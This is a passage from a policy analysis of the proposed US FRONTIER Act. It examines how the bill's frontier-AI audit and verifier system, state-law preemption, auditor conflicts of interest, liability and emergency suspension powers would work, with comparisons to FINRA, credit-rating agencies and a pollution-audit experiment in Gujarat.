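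The FRONTIER Act would require a frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, because a model that promised great medical advances could pass while being quite dangerous. Each verifier would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate.

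The verifier would report at least every six months, and its work would cover models used only inside the company. The company would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but could not itself block the model.

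The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time with a fresh written finding each time. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify a preliminary order, and could challenge a final order in court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

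| | FINRA | Regulatory markets | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | FINRA, under SEC oversight | Government sets the goal, verifiers the methods | Congress sets the goal, officials approve verifiers' methods |
| Who pays? | Members, through fees | The developer | The developer |
| Who can punish a company? | FINRA and the SEC | The verifier, within its licence | Courts, through fines; the Secretary, by suspending a model |
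| Can victims sue the checker? | Generally not | Depends on the law | Only for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures |

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another order like the Fable 5 letter, unless officials gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign armies.

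A larger gap is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. The verifiers might therefore have had no say over some of the year's most advanced models.

### What the states would give up

Both texts would block some state laws, known as preempting them, in exchange for federal rules. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than several. Thomas argues that those who want preemption cannot get it without votes from supporters of safety rules, who cannot pass a federal law if the industry opposes it.

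The draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. Bullock called its federal rules the best anyone had yet proposed but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to read "specifically regulating" broadly enough to strike down, for example, parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks grew. He would have considered it a very reasonable compromise to replace only the state laws on catastrophic risk with federal equivalents.

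The FRONTIER Act comes close to that trade. It blocks state requirements only on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, which matters because the bill contains none. But the preemption no longer has an end date.

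Congress might also cancel the state laws before the federal system could work. Khan warned of this under OpenAI's plan, and the FRONTIER Act has the same fault. It would preempt state laws as soon as it became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. They would not need a verifier until a year after officials licensed the first one. If licensing took six months, that requirement would begin a year and a half after the state laws lapsed. Congress could solve this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

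None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and there has been no public sign of a vote since. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump's opposition to regulation was making consensus harder.

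The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Their majorities may help a future version of the bill, but not necessarily this one. A group of House Democrats working on AI said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", so the new majority may want stricter rules and less preemption. Trump could also veto a new bill.

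### When the client pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor must be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but AI auditing has few of those, and Bullock notes that the law gives no agency explicit power to write more. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. This can happen without any dishonesty, because if two auditors sincerely disagree about an ambiguous test result, the client can hire the more lenient one next year.

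Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An official inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest was one cause, but the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. The SEC officially recognized the agencies, but this did not make them careful.

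The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Verifiers would have to disclose their sources of funding, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on how independent they were. A developer could still decline to renew the contract of a verifier it found too strict.

### How to make leniency unprofitable

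Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This penalty is severe, but it deters leniency only if the verifier expects officials to find out. Suppose a verifier's business is worth $100 million, and a harsh report would cost it $3 million on average in lost contracts. If only an accident would expose leniency, and the chance of that is 1%, the expected penalty is $1 million, so leniency is more profitable. If officials had one in ten assessments repeated, and a repeat always exposed leniency, the expected penalty would be at least $10 million. The bill lets the Under Secretary order repeat assessments but does not require any.

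The best evidence for private checks under public authority comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment on about 470 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) had some factories audited by randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose work was randomly rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than findings about whether an AI model is deceptive.

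Assigning verifiers to AI firms would weaken the competition for clients, which supporters of regulatory markets value. Fathom, a group that promotes the verifier model and works with Hadfield, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace. Verifiers could still compete for licences, or for a larger share of the assignments, by showing that their tests found more problems. Political resistance may be a bigger obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to many securities, but the final law only directed the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

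Developers could pay a levy into a public fund that hires the verifiers. If each of five companies needed $20 million of assessment a year (an invented figure), the total would be $100 million, the same as the draft's yearly budget for CAISI. The FRONTIER Act already charges developers a registration fee, so a levy would not be a radical addition. It would also be safer than annual funding from Congress, which a hostile majority could withhold.

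**Liability.** Bullock thought that only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage Illinois companies from hiring an auditor who approves everything. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove even this deterrent for its verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that had followed the rules would have a complete defence.

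There is a case for giving verifiers some protection from liability, since a small one could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe and might refuse work that risked bankrupting it. Lawsuits are also slow. The rating agency Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle claims about the ratings it issued before the 2008 financial crisis, but only in 2015. A fine for a careless report, whether or not anyone was hurt, would be easier to pay and would come sooner. The bill forbids verifiers to knowingly mislead officials but sets no fine for doing so, so the main penalty would be losing their licence.

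Assigning verifiers, paying them from a levy and repeating some of their work would do more than the precautions now in the bill. Together, these measures would remove most of what a verifier gains by pleasing a developer.

### One week before launch

With an industry body like FINRA, the company with the pathogen finding would have to wait until its model passed the further tests. The body's staff would judge the results, and the public agency could overrule them. Rivals on the board should have no vote, because they would gain from a competitor's delay. They might also oppose a delay to avoid setting a precedent that could later delay them.

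In a regulatory market, the private regulator would decide whether the company could proceed, provided its licence let it withhold approval. The law would also have to stop the company from immediately switching to a more lenient regulator. Under the Illinois law, the company itself would decide whether to proceed, and its auditor might learn of the finding months later.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would decide whether to launch the model unless the Secretary of Commerce intervened. The verifier could demand the test results, but the bill doesn't clearly require the company to volunteer them that day. If the verifier saw them at once and judged the danger imminent, it would notify the Secretary within three days, leaving at least four days before the launch. If it judged the danger serious but not imminent, it would have a week to send a supplementary report and the company would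 have another week to answer, by which time the model could already be on sale. The bill would not oblige the Secretary to act, even after an urgent warning.
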